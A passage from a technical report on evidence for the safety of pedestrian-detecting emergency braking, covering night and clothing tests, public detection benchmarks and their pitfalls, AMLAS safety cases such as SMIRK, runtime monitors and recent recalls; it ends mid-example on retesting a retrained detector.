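This works like a metamorphic test on a real car. Adding reflective strips should either make no difference to whether a car brakes or make it brake earlier, but it prevented two of the three cars from braking at all. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate bright segments instead of a human form, but they could not look inside the systems to check. Since two of the three cars had radar and two of the three failed, at least one car with radar failed.

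The experiment shows that these models have the weakness, but not how common it is among cars. The 59% is not an estimate for real streets, because the researchers chose the conditions and stopped many series early. They also used no significance tests because they had so few cars. The braking car's ODD starts at 5 lux, so the runs without street lighting would fall outside it, while the failures at 10 and 20 lux would fall inside it.

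### Real safety clothing and the standard dummy

Road workers usually wear strips on bright orange or yellow clothing, not on black, so AAA repeated its own night tests with a fluorescent shirt and trousers that meet the US standard for such clothing. The results differed by car:

| Car | Dummy avoided, ordinary clothes | Dummy avoided, high-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
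| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The total rose slightly, from 12 to 13 of 20, while the Accord stopped responding altogether. On its own, the Accord's result could be chance. If clothing made no difference, its two successes in ten runs would both have been in ordinary clothes 22% of the time. The result is more convincing alongside the IIHS result for another Honda, although the two cars may not use the same system.

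The standard dummy's clothing probably contributes to such failures. IIHS normally dresses its dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. In January 2026, Canada's representative told the UN working party on automated vehicles that braking systems had performed worse with some clothing colours and best with blue trousers and a black shirt, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026). Black is hard to see at night, so makers seem to have tuned their systems to the test. The evidence is indirect, since the session report includes no figures and nobody has shown how the makers trained these systems. Kidd and Spivey also warn that strict specifications for dummies may encourage narrow designs, and recommend that testers vary the clothing.

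### Planned UN tests at night

UN Regulation No. 152 may eventually include some of these conditions. In September 2025, Germany proposed work on night-time braking for pedestrians, based on research by its highway institute, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025). The working party then set up the group that met in Tokyo in November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group discussed light levels, scenarios and the dummy's specification there. Tests with only one light level and one outfit would not reveal the weakness found in the IIHS experiment.

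The September 2028 date for entry into force reported from Tokyo looks too early. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA* (2026) lists a work plan under which the group does not submit its formal draft until that month. The World Forum's vote and the six-month objection period would come after that. Unless the group speeds up, entry into force in 2029 is more realistic, with the transitional periods to follow.

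The group is also collecting accident data. A Finnish analysis of 75 fatal crashes between 2018 and 2023 involving cars with emergency braking found that the system had started to brake in only two. A study of fatal crashes leaves out every crash the systems prevented, so this finding doesn't show that they rarely work. In many of the 75, the system was not designed for the situation or the driver's actions kept it from braking.

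The representative of OICA, the international association of vehicle makers, warned in January that more demanding tests could increase false alarms. The group's terms of reference therefore include studying whether cars can avoid braking needlessly. One way to check this is a companion night test in which the road is empty and the car must keep going.

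## Using shared benchmarks as safety evidence

A public benchmark tests every detector on the same recorded scenes and needs only software, while a track test needs a finished car and covers only a few scenarios. Developers already publish benchmark scores, so a regulator or buyer may be tempted to treat a high score as evidence that a car is safe.

### KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset

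Three public datasets have shaped much of the research on detecting road users. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waymo Open Dataset. The table combines that paper's figures with those in *nuScenes* and on KITTI's official results page, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* (cvlibs).

| Dataset | Size | Places | Light and weather | Main score |
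|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (2012) | 7,481 training and 7,518 test images, 80,256 labelled objects | Karlsruhe | No night or rain | AP, with 50% overlap for pedestrians |
| nuScenes (2019) | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, 40,000 labelled frames | Boston and Singapore | 12% night, 19% rain | NDS |
| Waymo Open Dataset (2019) | 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds, 230,000 labelled frames | San Francisco, Mountain View and Phoenix | 10% night | AP, also weighted by orientation |

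The frame counts make these datasets look larger than they are. Waymo's 2.8 million three-dimensional pedestrian boxes belong to only about 23,000 tracks, each roughly one encounter. If the tracks are spread evenly, the 150 test scenes contain about 3,000 tracks. A detector that found every one of these pedestrians would at best support a claim that its miss rate is no more than 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the braking car's limit.

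In March 2026, the best KITTI entry for cars had an AP of 98.06% and the hundredth-ranked entry had 94.77%, so the benchmark can barely separate good car detectors any more. The best nuScenes NDS on HyperAI's unofficial list, *3D Object Detection On Nuscenes*, was 0.78 in November 2025.

Scores from different years are not always comparable. KITTI's organisers fixed a bug in 2017 that had counted some small boxes as false alarms, and in 2019 they changed how they calculate average precision.

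### Newer road datasets

Argoverse 2 comes from six US cities and has 1,000 scenes with 26 labelled categories, according to *SimPB++* (2026). *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) describes a dataset NVIDIA released in 2025, with about 1,700 hours of recordings from Europe and North America in varied weather and light. *TruckDrive* (2026) has about 165,000 labelled frames and lidar data up to 400 metres away, a range that suits motorway lorries better than cars in town.

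BDD100K is closer to what the braking car's camera would record. *CROWD* (2026) lists it as 100,000 front-view videos of about 40 seconds each, filmed by day and night. But its original release had only about one labelled frame per video, so testers can use it to measure a miss rate per frame but not per encounter.

Researchers have also begun to build benchmarks around rare situations and end-to-end driving, as *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) shows. All these collections are small compared with what companies can use. *STELLAR* (2026), for example, reports training detectors on more than 50 million driving examples.

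### Benchmarks for mobile robots

JRDB is probably the best-known person-detection dataset for robots. Researchers recorded it with a wheeled robot on a university campus, indoors and outdoors. On JRDB's *Leaderboard*, the leading entries in March 2026 had an average precision (AP) of about 76% at an overlap threshold of 0.3, 68% at 0.5 and 45% at 0.7. A warehouse operator would learn little from these figures about how well a detector would find a worker kneeling between pallets.

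ASTM, an American standards body, uses more physical tests. Its test method F3244 measures how well a driverless vehicle navigates a defined area. In F3265, an obstacle appears at close range in front of a moving vehicle, and testers measure how much kinetic energy the vehicle loses. These methods specify how to run and report a test, but whoever orders it sets the required result. They work well for a vehicle with a certified scanner, but for a machine-learned person detector they have the same weakness as the standard test cylinder.

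### Five premises between a score and a claim

Suppose the braking car's maker reports that its detector finds 99% of the pedestrians in a public test set, and concludes that the car will miss no more than 1% in use. The conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The data represent the car's ODD.
2. The reference data are right.
3. The test set did not guide the detector's development.
4. The metric reflects harm.
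5. The tested system is the one in the car.

If any one of them is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, however well the others hold.

### An average speed of 16 km/h

The braking car works at up to 50 km/h, but the nuScenes cars averaged 16 km/h. The nuScenes team also picked its scenes by hand from 15 hours of driving, looking for dense traffic, rare objects and dangerous situations. That makes the dataset more useful for finding failures, but its shares of night and rain don't show how often drivers meet these conditions. A maker can correct for this by weighting the results by exposure, but weighting can't make up for KITTI's lack of night and rain.

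Rare groups are another problem. In nuScenes, the least common of the 23 classes has about one label for every 10,000 labels of the most common class.

The cameras also differ. Waymo's front camera has 1,920 pixels across about 50 degrees, which gives a focal length of roughly 2,040 pixels. An adult 31 metres away is therefore about 112 pixels tall, compared with 55 in the braking car's camera. A good Waymo result at 31 metres is some evidence of how the braking car would perform at 15 metres, but that is too short a distance to stop from 50 km/h. The nuScenes front camera is a better match, since the same adult would be about 63 pixels tall.

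### Labels that limit the score

People could not recognise about 2% of the labelled objects at KITTI's "hard" level, so cvlibs gives 98% as the highest possible recall and ranks entries on the "moderate" level. On the hard level, even an ideal detector would have a measured miss rate of about 2%, which is 200 times the braking car's target.

*Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out that the nuScenes labels also leave out road users who are completely hidden from the car's sensors. The benchmark therefore can't be used to estimate how often a road user, such as a child standing behind a van, is hidden in this way.

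Waymo's annotators labelled the camera images separately from the lidar data. This is better for testing a camera-only car, because a pedestrian whom the lidar barely detected is still labelled if she is visible in the image.

### Test scenes that developers have already seen

Sometimes the test data are also in the training set. *Camera and LiDAR BEV Fusion for Cooperative 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that 44 of the 50 public test frames of TUMTraf V2X, a dataset recorded by a car and roadside sensors, also appeared with their labels in the released training and development data. The researchers noticed the overlap during a routine check while working on their detector.

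It is more common to report results on the nuScenes development set, whose labels are public. *Foundation4D* (2026) does this, following earlier work. Developers can then look at every mistake their detector makes on that set and fix it before publishing.

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023), the online-mapping study mentioned earlier, found the same streets in both training and test data. About 80% of nuScenes development samples and 85% of test samples lie within five metres of a training sample. *Polymap* (2025) argues that this overlap doesn't affect object detection, since the objects change between visits.

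In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) measured the effect on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores the driving plans of end-to-end models. They trained each model twice, once on the original training data and once on data from separate areas, then compared both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The three models that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower (out of 100) after training on separate areas. A model without sensors lost 1.5 points, so the change in training data explains part of the drop.

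The averages understate the problem. The best model's average score fell only from 93.2 to 89.7, but it failed completely in 5.5% of scenes, up from 2.7%.

*BhopalMLS* (2026) found no such inflation on a lidar benchmark. Its best model scored 71.29% on test scenes that did not overlap with places in the training set and 71.28% on the whole test set. This is weaker evidence than Poh and colleagues' experiment, because the two scores come from different sets of scenes, which draw on two recording routes in different proportions.

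Much of the drop in NAVSIM scores came from models leaving the road, so the effect is probably smaller for a pedestrian detector than for driving or online mapping models. But none of these studies measured missed pedestrians. Waymo avoids the problem by taking its test scenes from a separate area from its training scenes.

### New test images after ten years

Even a clean test set may become unreliable if thousands of researchers keep choosing whatever scores best on it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that this is because the usual statistical guarantee assumes a model independent of the test data.

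*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examined how much repeated use of the same test sets had distorted reported accuracy. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs for comparing image classifiers, and CIFAR-10 is a smaller one with ten classes. Researchers had used both for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues repeated the original collection procedures to build new test sets, with 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, and ran published classifiers on the old and new sets. Accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and by 3–15% on CIFAR-10.

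They divided the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap comes from tuning to the old test set, and the distribution gap comes from any difference in difficulty between the two sets. Sampling error was about one percentage point, far too little to explain the drop. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed. If tuning had caused the drop, newer classifiers should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, because their developers had seen more test results. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

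*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) supported this explanation. The two ImageNet sets were supposed to match in how often people judged that an image fitted its label, but measurement errors made them look more closely matched than they were. After a correction, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained.

Evidence from Kaggle, a site where teams repeatedly submit models against a public test set, is also reassuring. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions. The organisers had fresh data from the same sources, and the study found little overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that these results surprised its own authors.

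Overfitting does happen, however. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) produced it in a simple experiment where an analyst used the same held-out data to select variables and to score the resulting classifier. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 40% of automated tuning runs, the chosen settings did worse on new data than settings already tried.

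This evidence justifies trusting most rankings, but it does not support the braking car's safety claim. A test set of 10,000 images is too small to reveal overfitting of 0.1 percentage points. That amount does not matter when comparing classifiers at 80% accuracy, but for the braking car it means one extra miss in 1,000, which is ten times the entire allowed miss rate.

### Future frames and one-second delays

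Hoss and colleagues explain that benchmark metrics mostly measure average similarity to the labels and are meant to rank algorithms, not to set a pass mark. For example, if a detector locates a pedestrian correctly but gets her orientation wrong by 90 degrees, Waymo's orientation-weighted AP counts only half a detection, even though a braking car would still stop for her. Hoss and colleagues also cite work showing that the ranking of nuScenes entries would change significantly if mAP were replaced by PKL, which measures changes in the planned path.

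A benchmark score may also come from a system that no car could use while driving. *Foundation4D* starts from a detector trained on a company's own data, replaces its classifier and retrains all its parameters for nuScenes. It then processes eight labelled frames at a time, at two frames per second, so a detection in the first frame can use images recorded up to 3.5 seconds later. That is legitimate for labelling recordings, but a car at 50 km/h would travel almost 49 metres while waiting for those images.

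Speed is another difference. The fourth-best KITTI entry for cars takes one second per image, during which the braking car would travel 14 metres. Hoss and colleagues add that benchmarks rarely examine the sensor hardware. A maker that wants to use a public score as evidence should at least obtain it with the production version of its network, running on the production computer without access to future frames.

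### Uses that survive these objections

A bad benchmark result is usually stronger evidence than a good one. If a detector misses a fifth of the fully visible pedestrians within 20 metres in daylight, the maker needs a very good reason to continue with it. The misses could be due to a camera the detector wasn't trained on, so the maker should check a sample of them before rejecting the detector.

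Benchmarks have also exposed weaknesses shared by a whole field. *Pedestrian Detection* (2011) evaluated the detectors of its time and found that they performed disappointingly on pedestrians who were partly hidden or appeared at low resolution. Modern detectors do far better, but the braking car's maker can still use this finding to decide where to look for weaknesses first.

The safest use of a shared benchmark is probably to compare two versions of one detector, because the camera, labels and streets stay the same. Comparisons between different models are less exact. The four models that Poh and colleagues tested kept their ranking in new places, but one model's lead over another shrank from 6.4 to 4.2 points.

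Public data also let outsiders check a claim. A university can rerun a maker's published detector. Outsiders found the leaks in TUMTraf and NAVSIM because they could download the data.

### What a safety benchmark would need

A benchmark that supports safety claims would have to keep its test data hidden, but makers will want to try again after failing. Suppose a maker may submit up to *k* detectors and learns only whether each one passed, and a detector passes if it misses nobody in *n* encounters. To keep the chance of passing any detector with a miss rate of *p* or worse below 5%, the operator needs

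k · (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(k / 0.05) / p

For ten attempts at the braking car's target, *n* is about 53,000, compared with 30,000 for a single attempt. The increase is modest, but the larger figure is valid only if the operator reveals nothing about a failed attempt except that it failed.

Outsiders cannot find labeling errors in a hidden test set. The benchmark's operator can reduce this problem by replacing the test set after each round and publishing the old one. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) similarly recommends keeping several test sets and turning each into a development set after its round.

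The operator should publish separate results for children, wheelchair users, low light and rain, with the number of encounters in each group. Because makers use different cameras, the operator could record everything with a standard camera and ask each maker to show, on a smaller set of paired recordings, that its own camera gives the same detections and misses. Software can shrink Waymo's images until a pedestrian has the right number of pixels, but it cannot show how the scene would look from another height or through another windscreen. Testing each maker's own car would avoid the problem but cost much more.

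The operator should be independent of the makers and run the software itself. A common output format would make this easier. A focus group of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, proposed one in 2022. According to ITU's *Automotive Artificial Intelligence Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility* (2023), every system would convert its description of the surroundings into a list of objects in the same format, with positions, speeds, classes and confidence values. An outside assessor could then score any system. The group left the metrics and thresholds to future work.

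Cost is the most serious objection to such a benchmark. Recording 53,000 suitable encounters for every round is probably unrealistic. An operator could more plausibly collect about 3,000 and test for a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. The maker would still have to supply the rest of the evidence, but authorities would have a common minimum standard.

### NIST, Euro NCAP and MLPerf Automotive

Three existing programmes have some of these features. NIST, the US standards institute, tests face-recognition software. MLPerf Automotive comes from MLCommons, an industry group that compares computing hardware.

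| Programme | What it tests | Who runs the test | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition | Software that developers submit | NIST, on photographs it keeps hidden | Error rates, including by demographic group |
| Euro NCAP | Complete cars | Test laboratories, in published scenarios | A star rating |
| MLPerf Automotive | Computers running specified networks | The companies themselves, with review by others | Speed, at a required accuracy |

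NIST's face-recognition testing is the best model for keeping test data hidden and reporting results by subgroup. In 2019 NIST reported that false-positive rates often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, a difference that an overall average would not have shown. It sets no pass mark, so each buyer decides what is acceptable. Its method is harder to copy for cars because a car's detector depends on that car's own cameras, while face-recognition software has to work with photographs from many cameras.

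Euro NCAP avoids that difficulty by testing the finished car, and its ratings give carmakers a commercial reason to improve. But carmakers know the scenarios in advance, and tests with a standard dummy led to the problems with clothing described earlier.

MLPerf Automotive has a narrower scope. It measures how fast a computer runs a neural network, and requires the output to stay close to a reference accuracy. A fast result does not show that this accuracy is enough to protect pedestrians. Testing speed and accuracy together is still useful for the braking car, whose maker also needs to show that its detector stays accurate when it runs as fast as the car requires.

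### PRISSMA and KI Absicherung

Two national projects have tried to develop shared methods instead of a single score. PRISSMA, a French project that ran from April 2021 to April 2024, included research institutes, the national metrology laboratory LNE, the test organisation UTAC and companies such as Valeo. *Methodology, Procedures and Protocols for Evaluation of Applications and Virtual Test Facilities*, by Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues, describes the project's procedures for testing AI-based systems in simulation.

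Their framework starts with a description of the real service, then moves to a controlled test site and a digital copy of that site. They also check the simulated sensors separately. For example, they photograph calibration charts with real cameras and simulated versions of them, then compare properties such as lens distortion and darkening towards the edges. An operator could use such checks when adapting a benchmark to different cameras. These checks don't show whether a detector misses the same people in real and simulated images, so paired tests would still be necessary.

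KI Absicherung, a German project that ran from 2019 to 2022, is closer to the running example because its test case was pedestrian detection. Car makers, suppliers and research institutes created synthetic images of street scenes with exact labels. They used these images to study typical weaknesses of neural networks, develop metrics and countermeasures, and work out how the results could support a safety argument. The project gave companies that normally keep their methods private a common example to work on, but it did not give authorities a pass mark for pedestrian detectors.

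## Assembling the safety case and keeping it valid after release

After testing its detector on data, in simulation and on a track, a carmaker has to explain in a safety case why the results justify selling the car. The new UN rules require a safety case for automated vehicles.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters". Evidence is something an assessor can examine, such as a test log. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, here by showing that the test encounters were independent and typical of dangerous ones. An assumption is a statement the argument relies on without proof, such as "the brakes can slow the vehicle at 5 m/s² on a wet road".

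Engineers divide a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. They often draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, evidence and assumptions. Teams can reuse the structure of an argument from an earlier project, but Paterson and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous if the structure doesn't suit the new system.

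Salay and colleagues recommend that the steps between claims be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. If a maker shows only that its detector finds pedestrians and that its brakes work, it hasn't shown that the car stops in time, because the detection could come too late. The argument needs a third claim about timing. When every step is deductive, the maker has to generalise from test results, which is always uncertain, only at the lowest level of the argument.

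### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York method whose data criteria appeared earlier, organises this work into six stages. Hawkins and colleagues issued the first version as guidance only, so nobody has to follow it. Each stage produces evidence and one part of the argument. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a detector for stop signs:

| Stage | What the team has to show | Stop-sign example |
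|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirements apply to the learned component, and in which vehicle and surroundings | Find signs on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 metres, and place them within 1.2 metres |
| 2. Requirements | That measurable requirements for the model capture those of stage 1 | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | That the data are good enough to train and test the model | Remove German signs not used in Britain, and add synthetic images of heavy rain |
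| 4. Learning | That the type of model and the training choices are suitable | Train many candidates and choose the best balance of misses and false alarms |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets its requirements on data its developers never used | Add artificial fog until the score falls below 0.90 |
| 6. Deployment | That the model still works in the vehicle, and continues to | Repeat the tests after simplifying the network for the car's computer |

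A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the detector fails in thin fog, for example, the team may need more foggy images or a stricter requirement.

Stage 2 is the weakest part of the example. A mean average precision of 0.90 doesn't guarantee that the detector finds a sign in 95% of frames, because the score combines several kinds of error. Paterson and colleagues require the team to show that its threshold satisfies all the stage 1 requirements, but they list the choice of precise metrics among their open questions. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the maker needs a wider safety case for the rest of the car.

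### SMIRK's requirements and simulated pedestrians

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies all six stages of AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and publishes the resulting 34 documents and records. The Swedish researchers and companies that developed the system believe this is the first complete use of AMLAS by anyone other than its authors.

SMIRK is designed for a very small ODD: a country road in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When its radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that look unlike the training data. The car brakes only if the object passes both checks.

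The developers considered two hazards, a missed pedestrian and a needless stop. They judged the missed pedestrian more severe, but thought a driver could often still brake, whereas nobody in the car could prevent a sudden needless stop. They added the anomaly detector to prevent such stops.

All the images came from a simulator. Eight human figures each appeared in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, and five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, appeared in 20 each. The developers trained the detector on three of the human figures and used two others for their own tests. They kept the last three (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker) for verification.

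### Four limits that neither version meets in full

The table compares four written requirements with the results on the verification images.

| Measure | Written limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
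| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produces too many false detections. Adding the anomaly detector fixes that but causes too many repeated misses, so neither version meets all four limits. The developers still concluded that SMIRK meets every requirement, because they tested repeated misses against a limit of 3%. The written requirement allows 1%, and they don't explain the difference.

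Two further requirements were easily met. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50, and the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds to process, about half the time allowed.

The anomaly detector raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. According to the published breakdown, 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses were of the construction worker. Every human figure appeared in the same scenarios, so he should be within 50 metres in about 29,000 images. His miss rate would therefore be almost 9%, above the 7% limit. The figures in the training data wore casual and business clothes, so the detector probably flagged his work clothes as anomalous. The developers examined the results for children more closely, but did not do the same for the construction worker.

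Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it also treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, so one wrong rejection can prevent the car from braking at all.

The complete system did better in the simulator. It began braking in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23, and it never braked for a simple shape. It also passed repeat runs with slightly altered speeds and distances. But only eight of these runs included the construction worker, and a system that failed in 9% of encounters with him would have a 47% chance of passing all eight.

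In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s. With a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², it should have slowed to about 11 m/s, so the result needs explaining.

The developers warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They gave every pedestrian the same radar signature, and their simulated scenes contain almost nothing that a detector could mistake for a person. They took the 93% limit from an AMLAS example and don't connect it to a tolerable number of crashes. SMIRK is a very good example of how to document a safety case, but its results give little evidence of how it would perform on a real street.

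### Combining several kinds of imperfect evidence

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains how a team can combine evidence when no single test is enough. He starts with an acceptance criterion, AC, the lowest acceptable probability that the system behaves as required when its stated assumptions hold:

P(requirements met | assumptions hold) ≥ AC

For the braking car's detector, AC would be 0.9999. The true probability depends on how often each situation occurs on the road, which nobody knows exactly. The team therefore uses the measured failure rate λ (failures divided by test inputs) and checks that 1 − λ is greater than AC. This works only if the test inputs reflect the situations in which people will use the car.

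Burton argues that such a measurement is usually not enough, and looks at how a failure develops. Suppose the training data contain few people in dark coats, so the network relies too much on contrast. This weakness has no effect until a woman in a dark coat stands beside a hedge. The network then misses her, and if nothing else in the system compensates, the car doesn't brake.

The team can collect evidence at each of these points. It can check whether adding images of dark coats reduced the weakness, and test the detector on people who contrast little with their background. It can also measure how often a second sensor or a monitor catches the remaining errors. Each kind of evidence has gaps, but the team learns more from combining them than from running a larger number of identical tests.

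As with two sensors, however, the gaps must not all have the same cause. If a data review and a targeted test both use a list of pedestrian types that leaves out wheelchair users, neither will reveal any weakness in detecting them.

If the combined evidence is still unconvincing, Burton expects the maker to limit the situations in which the system operates or accept that it will be available less often.

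### An argument for the braking car

The main claim in the braking car's safety case might be that the car brakes in time for pedestrians within its ODD, failing in no more than 3 of 10,000 dangerous encounters. The table lists the supporting claims that involve perception. A full safety case would also cover the brakes, needless stops and ordinary hardware and software faults.

| Supporting claim | Evidence from earlier steps | Main doubt |
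|---|---|---|
| One missed encounter in 10,000, with detection by 26 metres, is strict enough | Accident data and the stopping-distance calculation | The makers of the estimate may have misjudged how many dangerous encounters happen in poor light |
| The data cover the ODD | Counts for the 540 combinations of conditions | Nobody may have listed the condition that matters |
| The reference data are right | Lidar and roadside cameras on a sample of drives | Annotators, sensors and detector may overlook the same person |
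| The detector meets its target | No more than three misses in 77,500 independent encounters on new streets | The encounters may be easier than dangerous ones |
| The result applies to the finished car | Tests on the production computer and on a track | A track test covers few people and conditions |
| The claims stay true after release | Monitoring, incident reports and retesting | Many missed pedestrians leave no record |

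The fourth claim is the weakest because it extrapolates from mostly ordinary or staged encounters to real danger, when a child may be running or half hidden by a van. Collecting more ordinary encounters would make the measured miss rate more precise but would not make this extrapolation more reliable.

### Objections to safety cases

People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. SMIRK's unexplained change from 1% to 3% may be a slip, but a reviewer trying to disprove the claim would have been more likely to notice it.

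One remedy is to have a reviewer write counter-arguments. If the team claims that the test streets are new to the detector, the reviewer might object that a pretrained model had already learned from public images of them. The team then has to disprove the objection, change the claim or record the doubt as unresolved. This works best if the reviewer gets credit for finding problems.

Another objection is that a safety case can call its evidence "sufficient" without stating how confident anyone should be. Putting a number on every claim helps less than it seems to. If an argument needs ten claims and the team is 95% confident in each, the team's confidence that all ten are true is about 60% if the doubts are independent, and anywhere from 50% to 95% if they are related. The 95% is itself often a judgement. A maker can calculate statistical confidence for test results, but for most other claims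 it is more honest to state the doubt and what evidence would settle it.

Assessors may also depend on the developer for fees, data and future work. SMIRK's verification engineers did not help develop its model, but they worked for a company in the same project. Assessment would be more independent if an authority appointed the assessor, and if the assessor could choose some of the tests and inspect the raw results.

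Publishing detailed results also helps. Outsiders can find the problems with SMIRK's construction worker only because the developers did so. Few companies are likely to do the same. SMIRK's industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most records of who had contributed what.

These objections are good reasons not to accept a safety case on the developer's word, but weaker reasons to abandon safety cases. Without a written argument, an assessor would still have to judge the same claims, and doing so would be harder.

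### Monitors and unfamiliar input

A safety case depends on conditions that can change after release. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks the component while it operates, from offline monitoring, which looks for wider changes that make the original requirements unsuitable. For example, after hospitals began using an AI system to help diagnose prostate cancer, its team found that the system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team then had to revisit its original hazard analysis, which had missed this hazard.

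SMIRK's anomaly detector is an online monitor. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It learns to rebuild familiar pedestrians well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar object. The error is the average squared difference between the original pixels *x* and the rebuilt ones *x′*:

E = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

SMIRK rejects an object if E is above 0.004. The developers first tried whole images, which showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog but couldn't separate a cone from a pedestrian. They then used only the area around the detected object. The results were still unreliable at close range, so they switched the monitor off for objects less than 10 metres away.

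Such a monitor can prevent needless stops but cannot find missed pedestrians, because it examines only objects that the detector has reported. It can also cause misses by rejecting real pedestrians. If it rejected one in 1,000, that alone would be ten times the braking car's allowance for misses. It would be safer for the braking car to use a whole-image monitor that warns the driver about fog or a dirty windscreen but cannot cancel braking.

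### Learning from incidents

Drivers notice needless stops and complain about them, but they may never learn that the detector missed a pedestrian if they braked in time themselves. Where privacy law allows, the maker can look for these misses by saving a short video whenever a driver brakes hard and the detector has reported nobody. Reviewers can then check whether someone was in front of the car.

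The maker should decide before release how many incidents will trigger an investigation. With a million cars and the illustrative target, it would expect about ten collisions a year from missed detections. Chance alone would produce 16 or more in fewer than 5% of years, so 16 in a year could be a reasonable trigger. The maker should not wait for 16, however, if three early collisions all involved wheelchair users.

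### Hyundai's camera software

In May 2026 Hyundai decided to recall 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles in the United States because their front-camera software could make them brake earlier than drivers expected. The company had received 376 reports in 18 months, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) it submitted to NHTSA. Four described crashes in which another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, allegedly injuring four people.

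Hyundai attributed the problem to conservative tuning of the software, which uses speed, driver input and the distance to surrounding vehicles. It began investigating in January 2025 after an owner's complaint and reproduced the behaviour in its own cars that June. It tested prototype software on a track in California in February 2026 and evaluated further tuning on tracks in South Korea from 31 March to 3 April. Hyundai first proposed a service campaign but decided on a recall after feedback from NHTSA.

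The new software changes when the brakes act and how close the vehicle ahead must be to trigger them. The recall report gives no number of test runs, results or pass mark. It also doesn't show whether the software uses machine learning or whether the cars still brake early enough in real emergencies. Retuning to avoid needless stops involves the same trade-off as raising a detector's confidence threshold, so a maker should test for both needless braking and late or missed braking after such a change.

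### Avride's lane changes

Avride, which tests self-driving cars with a supervising operator on board, reported 21 incidents to NHTSA between December 2025 and April 2026. The agency opened an investigation in May. In August, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles because the software could steer a car into an adjacent lane too close to another vehicle (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, 2026).

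Avride had already released three updates between January and March that limited sideways movements and blocked lane changes when they might cause a conflict. It finished installing them on 27 April, and later began adding a collision warning for the operator. The recall report lists each software release, which helps an investigator determine what a car was running during an incident, but it doesn't describe any tests of the changes. The fault also seems to involve driving decisions more than perception, so the case is mainly useful as an example of how incident reports can lead to a recall.

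### Retesting a retrained detector

Paterson and colleagues apply the deployment stage of AMLAS to every update as well as the first release. Retraining a neural network can change all its parameters, so developers cannot assume the retrained network will still detect the people it detected before.

Suppose a maker keeps a set of 10,000 difficult encounters and runs the old and new versions on all of them:

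| | New version detects | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version detects** | 9,520 | 80 |
| **Old version misses** | 180 | 220 |

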